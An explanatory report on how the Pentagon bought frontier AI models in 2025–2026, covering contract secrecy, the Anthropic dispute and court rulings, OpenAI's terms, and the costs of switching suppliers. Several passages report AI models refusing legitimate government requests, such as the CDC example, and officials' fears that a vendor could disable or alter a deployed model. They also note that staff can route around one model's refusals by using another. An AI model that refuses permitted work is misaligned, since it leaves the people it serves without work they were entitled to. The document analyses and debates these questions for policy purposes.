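The Pentagon didn't have to notify Congress of any of the four 2025 awards, because each was well below the $500 million threshold for prototypes. An official must write an internal finding when the Pentagon expects a prototype to cost more than $100 million, but the U.S. Code doesn't require anyone to send it to Congress. Lawmakers could still ask for it. If no finding exists, that would suggest CDAO never expected to spend more than half of the $200 million it announced for each company.

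A 2018 act required yearly reports to Congress on the purpose and status of each OT prototype project, with examples of successes and problems, but only until the end of 2023. The frontier AI agreements came later, so those reports don't cover them. A 2021 act requires yearly reports on the use and funding of OTs, with no end date. It also required the Pentagon to set up procedures for a public, searchable database of individual agreements, though the defense secretary can leave out agreements on national security grounds.

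Even a complete database would list names, dates and amounts, but not contract terms. The 2021 act also required the Pentagon to link each prototype to the production deals that followed it. In September 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon still didn't track which prototypes had led to production contracts under the standard rules, so Congress can't easily find out how often a small trial turns into a large purchase.

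Members can also ask GAO to investigate. Concerns in Congress about competition and about models trained on flawed data led to GAO's April 2026 review, but the contracts it covered predate the frontier agreements. GAO may be able to use its right to examine the companies' own records to look more closely at those agreements, unless an exception applies.

A committee can subpoena documents, but an individual member can only ask for them, as Senator Warren did with xAI's agreement. The Pentagon replies to members directly, so the public sees a reply only if one side releases it.

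### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Some secrecy is easy to defend. A description of how OpenAI monitors its models on a classified network could help an enemy or a dishonest insider evade the monitoring. Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping their technical plans from rivals. If all proposals became public, some firms might stop submitting them, and OTs exist partly to attract firms that avoid government work.

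These reasons apply much less to the limits on use. OpenAI has described its ban on using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, and Evans says the signed agreement reflects all of these restrictions. An enemy would learn little from the published clauses that OpenAI has not already announced. Publication would show whether the clauses contain exceptions, and whether they bind the military or only describe what the law already requires.

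Outsiders can't currently check what limits AI companies have obtained in their Pentagon contracts. When The Intercept (2026) asked OpenAI for its contract language in March, a spokesperson sent links to earlier statements by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. OpenAI had published only snippets of the agreement. Built In noted that a thorough comparison with Anthropic's contract was impossible because neither contract was fully public. A company negotiating with the Pentagon also can't verify what limits its competitors obtained, so it can't tell whether it is asking for something the Pentagon has already granted to others.

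A company that releases only part of an agreement chooses which parts the public sees. OpenAI may have described its agreement accurately, and the one detail outsiders could check, the embedded engineers, matched its description. But the company has a commercial reason to emphasize the safeguards, and the Pentagon has little reason to correct it.

Jessica Tillipman argues that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI, in place of laws and regulations, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026). If that is right, secrecy does more harm here than in an ordinary purchase. The public can read and debate a surveillance bill before Congress votes on it, but it can't debate a contract clause that the government has blacked out. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, complains more broadly that minimal transparency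 has protected military AI from scrutiny by the public and lawmakers.

The strongest reply is that the defense committees, unlike the public, could read the full agreements without exposing anything to an enemy, because they routinely handle classified information. That would answer much of the objection if the committees had the agreements and used them. But the law doesn't require the Pentagon to hand them over, so a committee that wants to compare OpenAI's agreement with the company's public description would first have to ask for it.

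## Who sets the limits on how the military uses a model?

Undisclosed contract clauses cover matters such as whether the military may use a commercial model for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed those two uses. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any legal purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to bar the company from federal business, and two courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted legally.

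### Contract terms and technical safeguards

A vendor can write limits on a customer's use of a model into the contract, usually by requiring the customer to accept a usage policy. It can also build limits into the product, by training the model to refuse some requests or by running separate software that monitors requests and blocks some of them.

The limits on Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security agencies, came mostly from the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, with Judge Rita Lin setting out the facts neither side disputed. Anthropic's commercial service detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, but Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores for prompts, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the military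 was also looser, allowing offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans and could not directly see what the military did with the model, so it would have had to learn of any violation from someone else.

Technical limits work immediately but can block legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Still, a similar refusal in a military operation could do a lot of damage before anyone fixed it.

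### What a vendor can do about a breach

Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* why a vendor can do little if the government breaks a term. Under a FAR contract, the government can order changes or end the contract for its own convenience. A company that objects usually has to keep working and bring a claim later under the Contract Disputes Act, which normally leads to money rather than an order that the government stop.

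That act does not apply to OTs. The parties can copy its procedures into their agreement or write their own, but they need not do either. An OT could therefore protect a vendor better than a FAR contract, for example by letting the vendor suspend service during a dispute, or it could leave the vendor with no useful remedy. OpenAI's agreement for classified networks is an amendment to its prototype OT, so OpenAI's remedies depend on what it negotiated.

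Buying through an integrator further complicates who sets the limits. Claude reached classified networks inside Palantir's software, and the companies whose platforms carried Claude were the ones that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If a military user had broken the policy, Anthropic's clearest claim would probably have been against one of those companies.

A vendor may also have a right to end the agreement, but doing so comes only after a breach and takes the model away from every user, including those who did nothing wrong. Termination may also fail in wartime. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders depended on Claude so heavily that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until it had a replacement. Of these protections, only a technical safeguard that the vendor controls can stop a use before it happens.

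### The January memo and Anthropic's two refusals

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo requiring every Pentagon contract for AI services to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, or by early July. He also directed the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording could cover built-in safeguards as well as contract terms. According to the memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

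Tillipman traces the dispute to this memo, but the court's account starts earlier. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon said the company must first drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The memo later extended this demand to every AI contract.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could cause.

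From December until early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael traded emails and draft clauses. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for anything beyond its usage policy, and read the remark as an offer to allow exceptions. Both descriptions seem fair, since a company could sincerely offer this as flexibility and a commander could still see it as having to phone a supplier for permission during a battle.

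At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth said could force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. That week the Pentagon also offered terms that used some of Anthropic's language, a person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg Government. Anthropic thought these terms would still let the Pentagon set the limits aside when it considered that necessary.

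Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. But he required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the Pentagon replaced Claude on its classified systems.

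### The supply chain risk designation

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary keep a risky supplier out of national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security, gives agencies a similar power. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it. The second has a similar list but ends with "otherwise manipulate", and the word "manipulate" later became important.

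Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during operations, leaving the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press and because its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. The claim about its leaders concerned a remark by an unnamed executive to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

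Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 act.

### Why the two courts disagree

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and struck most of them down on 27 August. She held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements, denied it a fair process, and broken the rules in section 3252. Her injunction also covers Trump's order to the agencies, although she rejected a separate claim that he had exceeded his powers. She said the Pentagon could still choose another vendor.

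Lin's reasoning on the risk itself matters most for other vendors. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A deployed model doesn't change on its own, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin found this hard to reconcile with the government's own conduct. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the same restrictions were in force. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

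The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April, all three judges on its panel issued an order refusing to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, which is quoted in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. They weighed a financial loss to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

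On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, describes the dispute over the statute. Anthropic argued that Congress was targeting hostile states and other bad actors. The majority held that the statute requires no bad motive. It read "manipulate" as to operate or control something skilfully and "deny" as to decline to grant something, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deceptive and deliberately subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor is certainly a risk if it is willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

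The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That fear makes more sense for a model trained to refuse than for the two bans in dispute, which Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. But a judge might reasonably suspect that a company strongly opposed to a use would also train its next model to refuse it.

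Neither ruling is final. The government planned to appeal Lin's August decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*), and its appeal against her earlier injunction had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The company argues that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

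That request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but they show that the full court is willing to step in. Until it acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the purchases that the 2018 act covers, while Lin's injunction protects the company's business with other agencies and with military contractors.

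### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks late on 27 February, hours after the ban. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and chief executive Sam Altman later admitted it was "rushed". The disclosed text allows any lawful use and refers to existing surveillance law and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. OpenAI says this means the rules "as they exist today", so a later, looser policy would not apply. Outsiders cannot check how that works without the full text.

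After a public backlash, Altman had announced changes by 2 March. The new text bars the military, "consistent with applicable laws", from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The company added that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use its services.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
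| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits tied to existing Pentagon policy; OpenAI also says its technology will not direct autonomous weapons |
| Who decides whether a use breaks the limit | Anthropic could insist on its own reading | Mostly the government |
| What could stop a use as it happens | Only refusals that training built into the model | The same, plus classifiers that OpenAI says it runs and updates itself |

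Suppose an Army analyst asks a model to combine records the government already holds into profiles of everyone who attended a protest, and government lawyers conclude that this is legal. Anthropic could call this mass surveillance and object under its ban, if it found out. Under OpenAI's terms, the lawyers' conclusion would largely settle whether the use was allowed. Tillipman points out that the word "intentionally" in those terms leaves another gap. If the analyst was working on base security and the profiles were a by-product, the Pentagon could argue that nobody had intentionally used the system for surveillance.

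OpenAI therefore has weaker clauses but more technical control than Anthropic had. It offers the service only through the cloud, where it says it can monitor use and check that nobody crosses its limits. Tillipman thinks this may be the most meaningful protection available. She also asks which provision prevails if OpenAI's safeguards block a lawful use. The answer may well be in the oversight section that the government blacked out. The January memo, and the clause the Pentagon wanted on "minimal refusal rates", suggest the Pentagon would want its lawful use to prevail. Altman told staff he hoped the government would work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he was relying on the quality of the models rather than on a firm right to block requests.

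### Can a contract stand in for a law?

Tillipman objects to making rules for military AI through contracts, which she calls "regulation by contract", for reasons beyond secrecy. The rules bind only the two parties that negotiated them, and either can push to change them a month later, whereas a statute on surveillance or autonomous weapons would apply to every vendor and agency. She thinks relaxing procurement rules makes the problem worse because it removes standard protections and leaves more to each negotiation. GSA has drafted an "any lawful" purpose clause for civilian contracts.

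She wants Congress and the courts, rather than vendors, to answer these questions. She criticizes Anthropic's bans as well as OpenAI's, because a private company could drop a good limit under commercial pressure. One objection is that Congress may take years, and a clause that binds one vendor is better than nothing in the meantime. She might accept that, but a clause can make the problem look solved when it isn't. The Anthropic lawsuits support her point about the limits of contracts. After months of litigation, two courts have ruled on whether the government could punish a vendor, but neither has ruled on whether the military may use AI for the two purposes that started the dispute.

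The Pentagon also says that public law should set the limits, but it concludes that if Congress hasn't banned a use, an elected president and the officials who answer to him should decide whether to adopt it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the argument more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but argues that a vendor the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. If every vendor wrote its own rules, troops would also face different limits depending on which model they used.

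This is a strong argument, and Anthropic concedes part of it. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But a company that won't sell its product for a certain use isn't commanding the military, especially if the buyer can go elsewhere. Anthropic's refusal on weapons also rested partly on its own tests. Similarly, a helicopter maker that states a maximum load isn't interfering with the chain of command, and a military that disagrees can buy another helicopter.

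The argument from democracy also depends on who decides what is lawful. Executive branch lawyers usually decide first, often in secret, and the question may never reach a court. "Any lawful use" therefore leaves the decision mainly to the executive, not to elected government as a whole. The Pentagon's case would be much stronger for a use that Congress had debated and authorized.

### Do more bidders mean fewer limits?

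A buyer with several good suppliers can choose the one that sets the fewest limits. Much of the evidence from 2026 fits this. Hegseth cited other vendors when he gave Anthropic its deadline, and OpenAI signed within hours of the ban. xAI accepted all lawful uses, and in May eight companies signed up for "lawful operational use". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". The remark was a jibe at a competitor, but it shows that he expected OpenAI to lose business by holding out.

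The Pentagon would have asked a sole-source supplier for the same terms, because the January memo covered every AI contract. Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to walk away when one company refused. The government also used threats that did not depend on competition. The Defense Production Act, if it worked at all, would have worked even on a company with no rivals, and a supply chain designation costs a vendor far more than one lost contract. Trade groups told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. If companies now offer the Pentagon looser terms, fear of a designation may explain it just as well as fear of losing a bid.

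Competition for employees and users pushed companies toward stricter limits. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days. It had also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, which would have stopped rivals from winning work by accepting fewer limits.

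Vendors compete for customers and staff as well as contracts, and some customers and staff want stricter limits. But they can only react to terms they know about. OpenAI had announced its deal and published some of the wording. Google's and xAI's terms for classified work got much less scrutiny, and there is no public sign that either company tightened them. The Pentagon could also have used competition to get better limits by giving credit to bidders that offered stronger safeguards. One dispute under one administration can't show how buyers in general behave.

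### Does a sole supplier get a veto?

The opposite worry is that a government with only one supplier has to accept that supplier's rules. Vincent reported that Michael objected to relying on one model mainly because it might fall behind its rivals. But relying on one company also gives that company bargaining power.

Anthropic had about as strong a position as a vendor could expect, but it still could not veto military uses of Claude. Its restrictions had been in place since the military began using Claude in 2024, and nothing in the court record shows that they stopped an operation. When it refused to drop the two bans, it lost the business, and the military reportedly went on using Claude in Iran. Its position won it a delay of several months, because the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately.

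A vendor can enforce a veto only through technical control, such as refusals trained into the model or safeguards that the vendor runs itself. By that measure, the Pentagon's worry applies more to OpenAI's cloud service than to Claude Gov, yet the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's service and banned Claude Gov. One explanation is that OpenAI had promised to allow any lawful use, so the Pentagon could treat a blocked request as a fault to fix.

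Having several suppliers makes this kind of veto much weaker. If one model refuses a lawful request during an operation, staff can try another that already runs on the same network. This benefits the military, since some refusals will be mistakes, but it also lets staff get around refusals that are right. One company's safeguards can keep its own model out of a use, but they can't prevent the use if a rival's model will do the work.

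## What makes an agency dependent on one AI supplier?

A second model on the same network helps the military only if staff can move their work to it. Moving takes more time and money as an agency builds more of its work around one model. The Pentagon had to spend that time and money in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its classified systems after a dispute over limits on its use.

### Where the cost of leaving comes from

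Changing the model can be the easy part of switching suppliers. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called it "simple to swap out the models". Commercial chat models mostly work alike, taking in text and returning text, so a programmer can often switch an application to another company's model with little new code.

An application may work badly after the agency changes models. A prompt that gets a short, accurate summary from one model may get a long or vague one from another, so the agency has to retest its prompts and rewrite some of them. Software that processes the model's answers can fail if the new model formats them differently. An agent, a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task by itself, is harder to move because a mistake in one step causes errors in the next. In March 2026, Pentagon developers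 were frustrated that they would lose the agents they had built to sift large amounts of data if the supplier changed, according to a Reuters story in Air Force Times (2026).

An agency that changes AI suppliers can usually take its documents with it, but not everything the old supplier's software made from them. Many AI systems search documents through an index of numbers that one model produces, and another company's model generally can't use that index, so the agency has to build a new one from the original files.

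A new supplier also needs security approval before its model can handle classified data, and the incumbent already has it. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

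Staff also have to relearn their work. They learn a model's weak points by trial and error, and Kahn worries that soon after a switch they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. An IT contractor said Pentagon technology staff hated the order to drop Claude because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI".

An agency that lacks data rights can find it much harder to replace its supplier. It may need the supplier's permission before it can give a competitor labelled images, model outputs or technical documents. Officials in the Maven program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, told GAO that before making awards they struggled to work out which rights they would need to promote future competition. This is hard because officials have to predict what a replacement supplier will need years later. If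 they ask for all the rights, the price goes up or bidders stay away.

Some officials told GAO that the government should put owning data ahead of buying algorithms. That seems right for frontier models, since several companies sell similar ones, but an agency can't replace its own records by going to another supplier. GAO had earlier found that weapons for which the Pentagon lacked data rights had lower readiness and higher upkeep costs.

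White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to encourage bidders to offer portable data and models, and to include contract terms on vendor lock-in. But the guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, where the Pentagon became dependent on Claude.

### How much extra can the incumbent charge?

A simple rule gives the upper limit. Suppose a rival offers an equally good service for *P* dollars a year, and moving to it costs *S* dollars once. The agency expects to need the service for *n* more years, and the incumbent charges *m* dollars a year more than the rival. Staying costs *n* × (*P* + *m*) in total, while leaving costs *n* × *P* + *S*. Staying is cheaper as long as *n* × *m* is less than *S*, so the most the incumbent can add each year is

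*m* = *S* ÷ *n*,

or the switching cost divided by the remaining years.

In a hypothetical case, an agency could buy a model service from a rival supplier for $10 million a year, but switching would cost $12 million: $5 million to rewrite and test prompts and software, $4 million for security approval, and $3 million for training and lost working time. If the agency needs the service for four more years, the incumbent can charge up to $13 million a year, $3 million more than the rival. Or it could charge the same $10 million for a service worth $3 million a year less to the agency.

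With eight years left, the limit falls to $1.5 million a year. The incumbent can extract a total of $12 million in both cases, because the agency would save that much by not moving.

The agency can lower the limit by keeping a second supplier ready. It would buy a few licences, get the second model through security approval and run its tests on both. Suppose this costs $1.5 million a year and cuts the cost of switching completely from $12 million to $4 million.

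| Invented figures, per year | Four years left | Eight years left |
|---|---|---|
| Most the incumbent can add, with no second supplier | $3.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Most the incumbent can add, with a second supplier ready | $1.0 million | $0.5 million |
| Cost of keeping the second supplier ready | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Effect on the agency's yearly bill | Saves $0.5 million | Costs $0.5 million more |

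On price alone, a second supplier is sometimes a waste of money. It is easier to justify if the agency could suddenly lose its main supplier. Suppose there is a 5% chance of that each year, and the disruption would cost $40 million without a second supplier but only $10 million with one. Having a second supplier then saves 5% of $30 million, or $1.5 million a year on average. That saving is enough to make a second supplier worthwhile with eight years left as well.

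Incumbents may charge less than the rule's maximum, perhaps because they don't know what a move would cost the agency or because they want more of its business. A fixed price also protects the agency until the contract comes up for renewal. The agency has the most bargaining power before it signs anything, when it has nothing to move. Suppliers that expect to profit later have a reason to compete hard then, and introductory prices for civilian agencies can be very low.

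Frontier AI complicates both halves of the rule. The leading supplier changes often, so the agency may expect a rival's advantage to last only a year. In the example, the advantage would then have to be worth the whole $12 million in that year to justify a move. But an agency has to retest its prompts whenever its current supplier releases a new version, so *S* should include only the extra work of changing companies. An agency that keeps good tests and updates often may therefore be less locked in than it thinks.

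### Replacing Claude

In late 2024, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. Mathews (2026) reported that the Pentagon mainly used it through Palantir. Pentagon official Emil Michael said other AI companies had not pursued large customers as aggressively by sending engineers to work alongside them (Ma, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, 2026).

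The Pentagon became more dependent on one supplier even though it bought from several. After the equal awards of July 2025, it had four frontier suppliers under contract, but for about seven months only one was on classified networks. Michael said the leadership recognised the problem after the January 2026 raid in Venezuela, when he told Hegseth how exposed the military would be if Claude stopped working.

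Officials expected the Pentagon to have difficulty separating from Anthropic. One said there would have to be "an orderly replacement", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). A day later, a senior Pentagon official predicted it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

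In March, estimates of the time needed to replace Anthropic's products varied widely. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from those used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems could take months, and Saunders estimated 12 to 18 months. Palantir also had to rebuild parts of Maven Smart System, its intelligence analysis and targeting platform, because it relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

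Users complained about lost productivity. An official said some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel. The IT contractor thought Claude was the best model available and said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Another senior official agreed that developers were frustrated but said they should not have relied on a single tool.

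Some people also delayed on purpose. A Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to delay, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Part of the delay came from people who expected the order to be dropped, so the delay is a poor measure of technical difficulty.

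Stopping the use of Claude was easier than replacing it. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel, citing the department's guidance, said the service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

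On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. He said all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. President Trump's six-month deadline had passed at the end of August, so even on this account the Pentagon would finish about a month late. On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact, Stan reported in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

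Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, and Sankar told the same interviewer that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Michael did not say whether the 90% measured systems, users, requests or something else, and the remaining 10% could include the hardest cases.

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026), an opinion article by Amos Toh and Margaret Mullins, argued on 26 October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. But its evidence that the military was struggling to remove Claude came from two news reports from March, so it doesn't contradict what Michael said in September. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have announced that the migration is complete.

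Claude could still return if the D.C. Circuit reverses its September ruling. A bipartisan group of former officials asked the court in October to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). Contractors faced the same uncertainty in March, when they had to decide whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

If Michael's account of Maven is right, the 12-to-18-month estimate was much too high for the most prominent system. But the Pentagon had two advantages that a civilian agency simply wanting a cheaper model would lack. xAI and OpenAI both had agreements for classified use by the end of February, and a presidential order during a war probably gave security reviews priority. The Pentagon was also replacing a fairly simple use of AI. Kahn described Claude's role on classified networks as closer to a chatbot on top of existing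 software than to an agent working on its own, and agents would be harder to replace.

Neither Michael nor Sankar gave a cost for Palantir's rebuilding, the repeated security reviews or the hours staff spent in Excel, and neither said who paid, so the episode can't supply a value for *S* in the rule. It doesn't test the rule's prediction about price either, because there is no sign that Anthropic used its position to charge more. The Pentagon feared losing access in the middle of an operation, which is the risk that the invented 5% chance represents.

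It is also hard to tell whether the military ended up with better or worse tools. Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both, but he gave no test results. If the military compared the newest ChatGPT with an older Claude, the comparison would favour ChatGPT whichever company was ahead. In the same week another US official said that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison unfairly favours Claude, because the official used a full commercial product at home and a restricted portal at work.

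### GenAI.mil: three models and few connections

That portal, GenAI.mil, gives Pentagon staff AI for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. The dispute kept Claude off it. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026), but it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). Grok joined the same day. All three models are cleared for sensitive unclassified data.

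The portal is open to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). On 22 September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said 1.7 million people had used it and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). Around 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI at the start of 2025, mostly through models the military had built itself. Two days after Mazol spoke, the headline of Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gave a higher figure. Both figures can be right only if the officials were counting different things.

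Users can chat with the models, upload files and set up ChatGPT for repeated jobs such as filling in travel forms. But the official who pays for Claude at home said "There's no API access", meaning that other software can't send requests to the models directly. The official could not put the AI inside an email inbox or build agents.

The complaint about agents is puzzling, because another official had said in April that staff had already built 100,000 of them on the portal, and in July a CDAO team was training sailors in Hawaii to build more. The two officials probably meant different things by "agent". Staff can apparently set up an assistant with its own instructions inside the portal, but without an API it would be hard to build one that works across their other software.

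These restrictions make staff less productive, but they also limit lock-in. Someone who only chats with Gemini can switch to ChatGPT in an afternoon and lose little more than some habits and saved prompts. Switching will get harder if the Pentagon connects the models to inboxes and databases, as the frustrated official would like. The Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on secret and top secret networks, where any replacement has to pass a stricter review.

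The 100,000 agents may already be a source of lock-in. Gemini was the only commercial model on the portal in April, so staff must have built them with Google's product. If the agents can't run on ChatGPT or Grok, Google has a lead that came from its eight months alone on the portal rather than from any comparison of the models. If they are mostly plain written instructions, staff could copy them to another model fairly easily. Whether the agents can move would be a good test of a defense official's promise of "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock".

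Stanley also said the department and the industry lack computing capacity, and that the department needs to match models more carefully to tasks. An agency that keeps a second supplier ready therefore has to check whether that supplier would have enough capacity to take over the whole workload at short notice. If it wouldn't, the second contract protects the agency much less than in the invented example.

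### What happened when the Pentagon tried to buy one cloud

The Pentagon had already argued about relying on one supplier when it bought cloud computing. Its Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract would have given one company up to $10 billion of work over ten years. The Pentagon thought one provider would be simpler to manage and easier to secure than several.

By June 2019 the Pentagon had narrowed the field for its cloud contract to Amazon and Microsoft, and Oracle, which it had eliminated, was suing. Dana Deasy, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, expected to award the contract in August and said that commands were already planning around it. He warned that delay would hurt troops most (Eversden, *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon*, 2019).

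A dispute over the JEDI cloud contract delayed the Pentagon's purchase by more than three years. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in October 2019, Amazon sued, and in February 2020 a judge stopped the work while the case went on. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021. In December 2022 it awarded the replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which made Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle eligible to compete for orders worth up to $9 billion in total.

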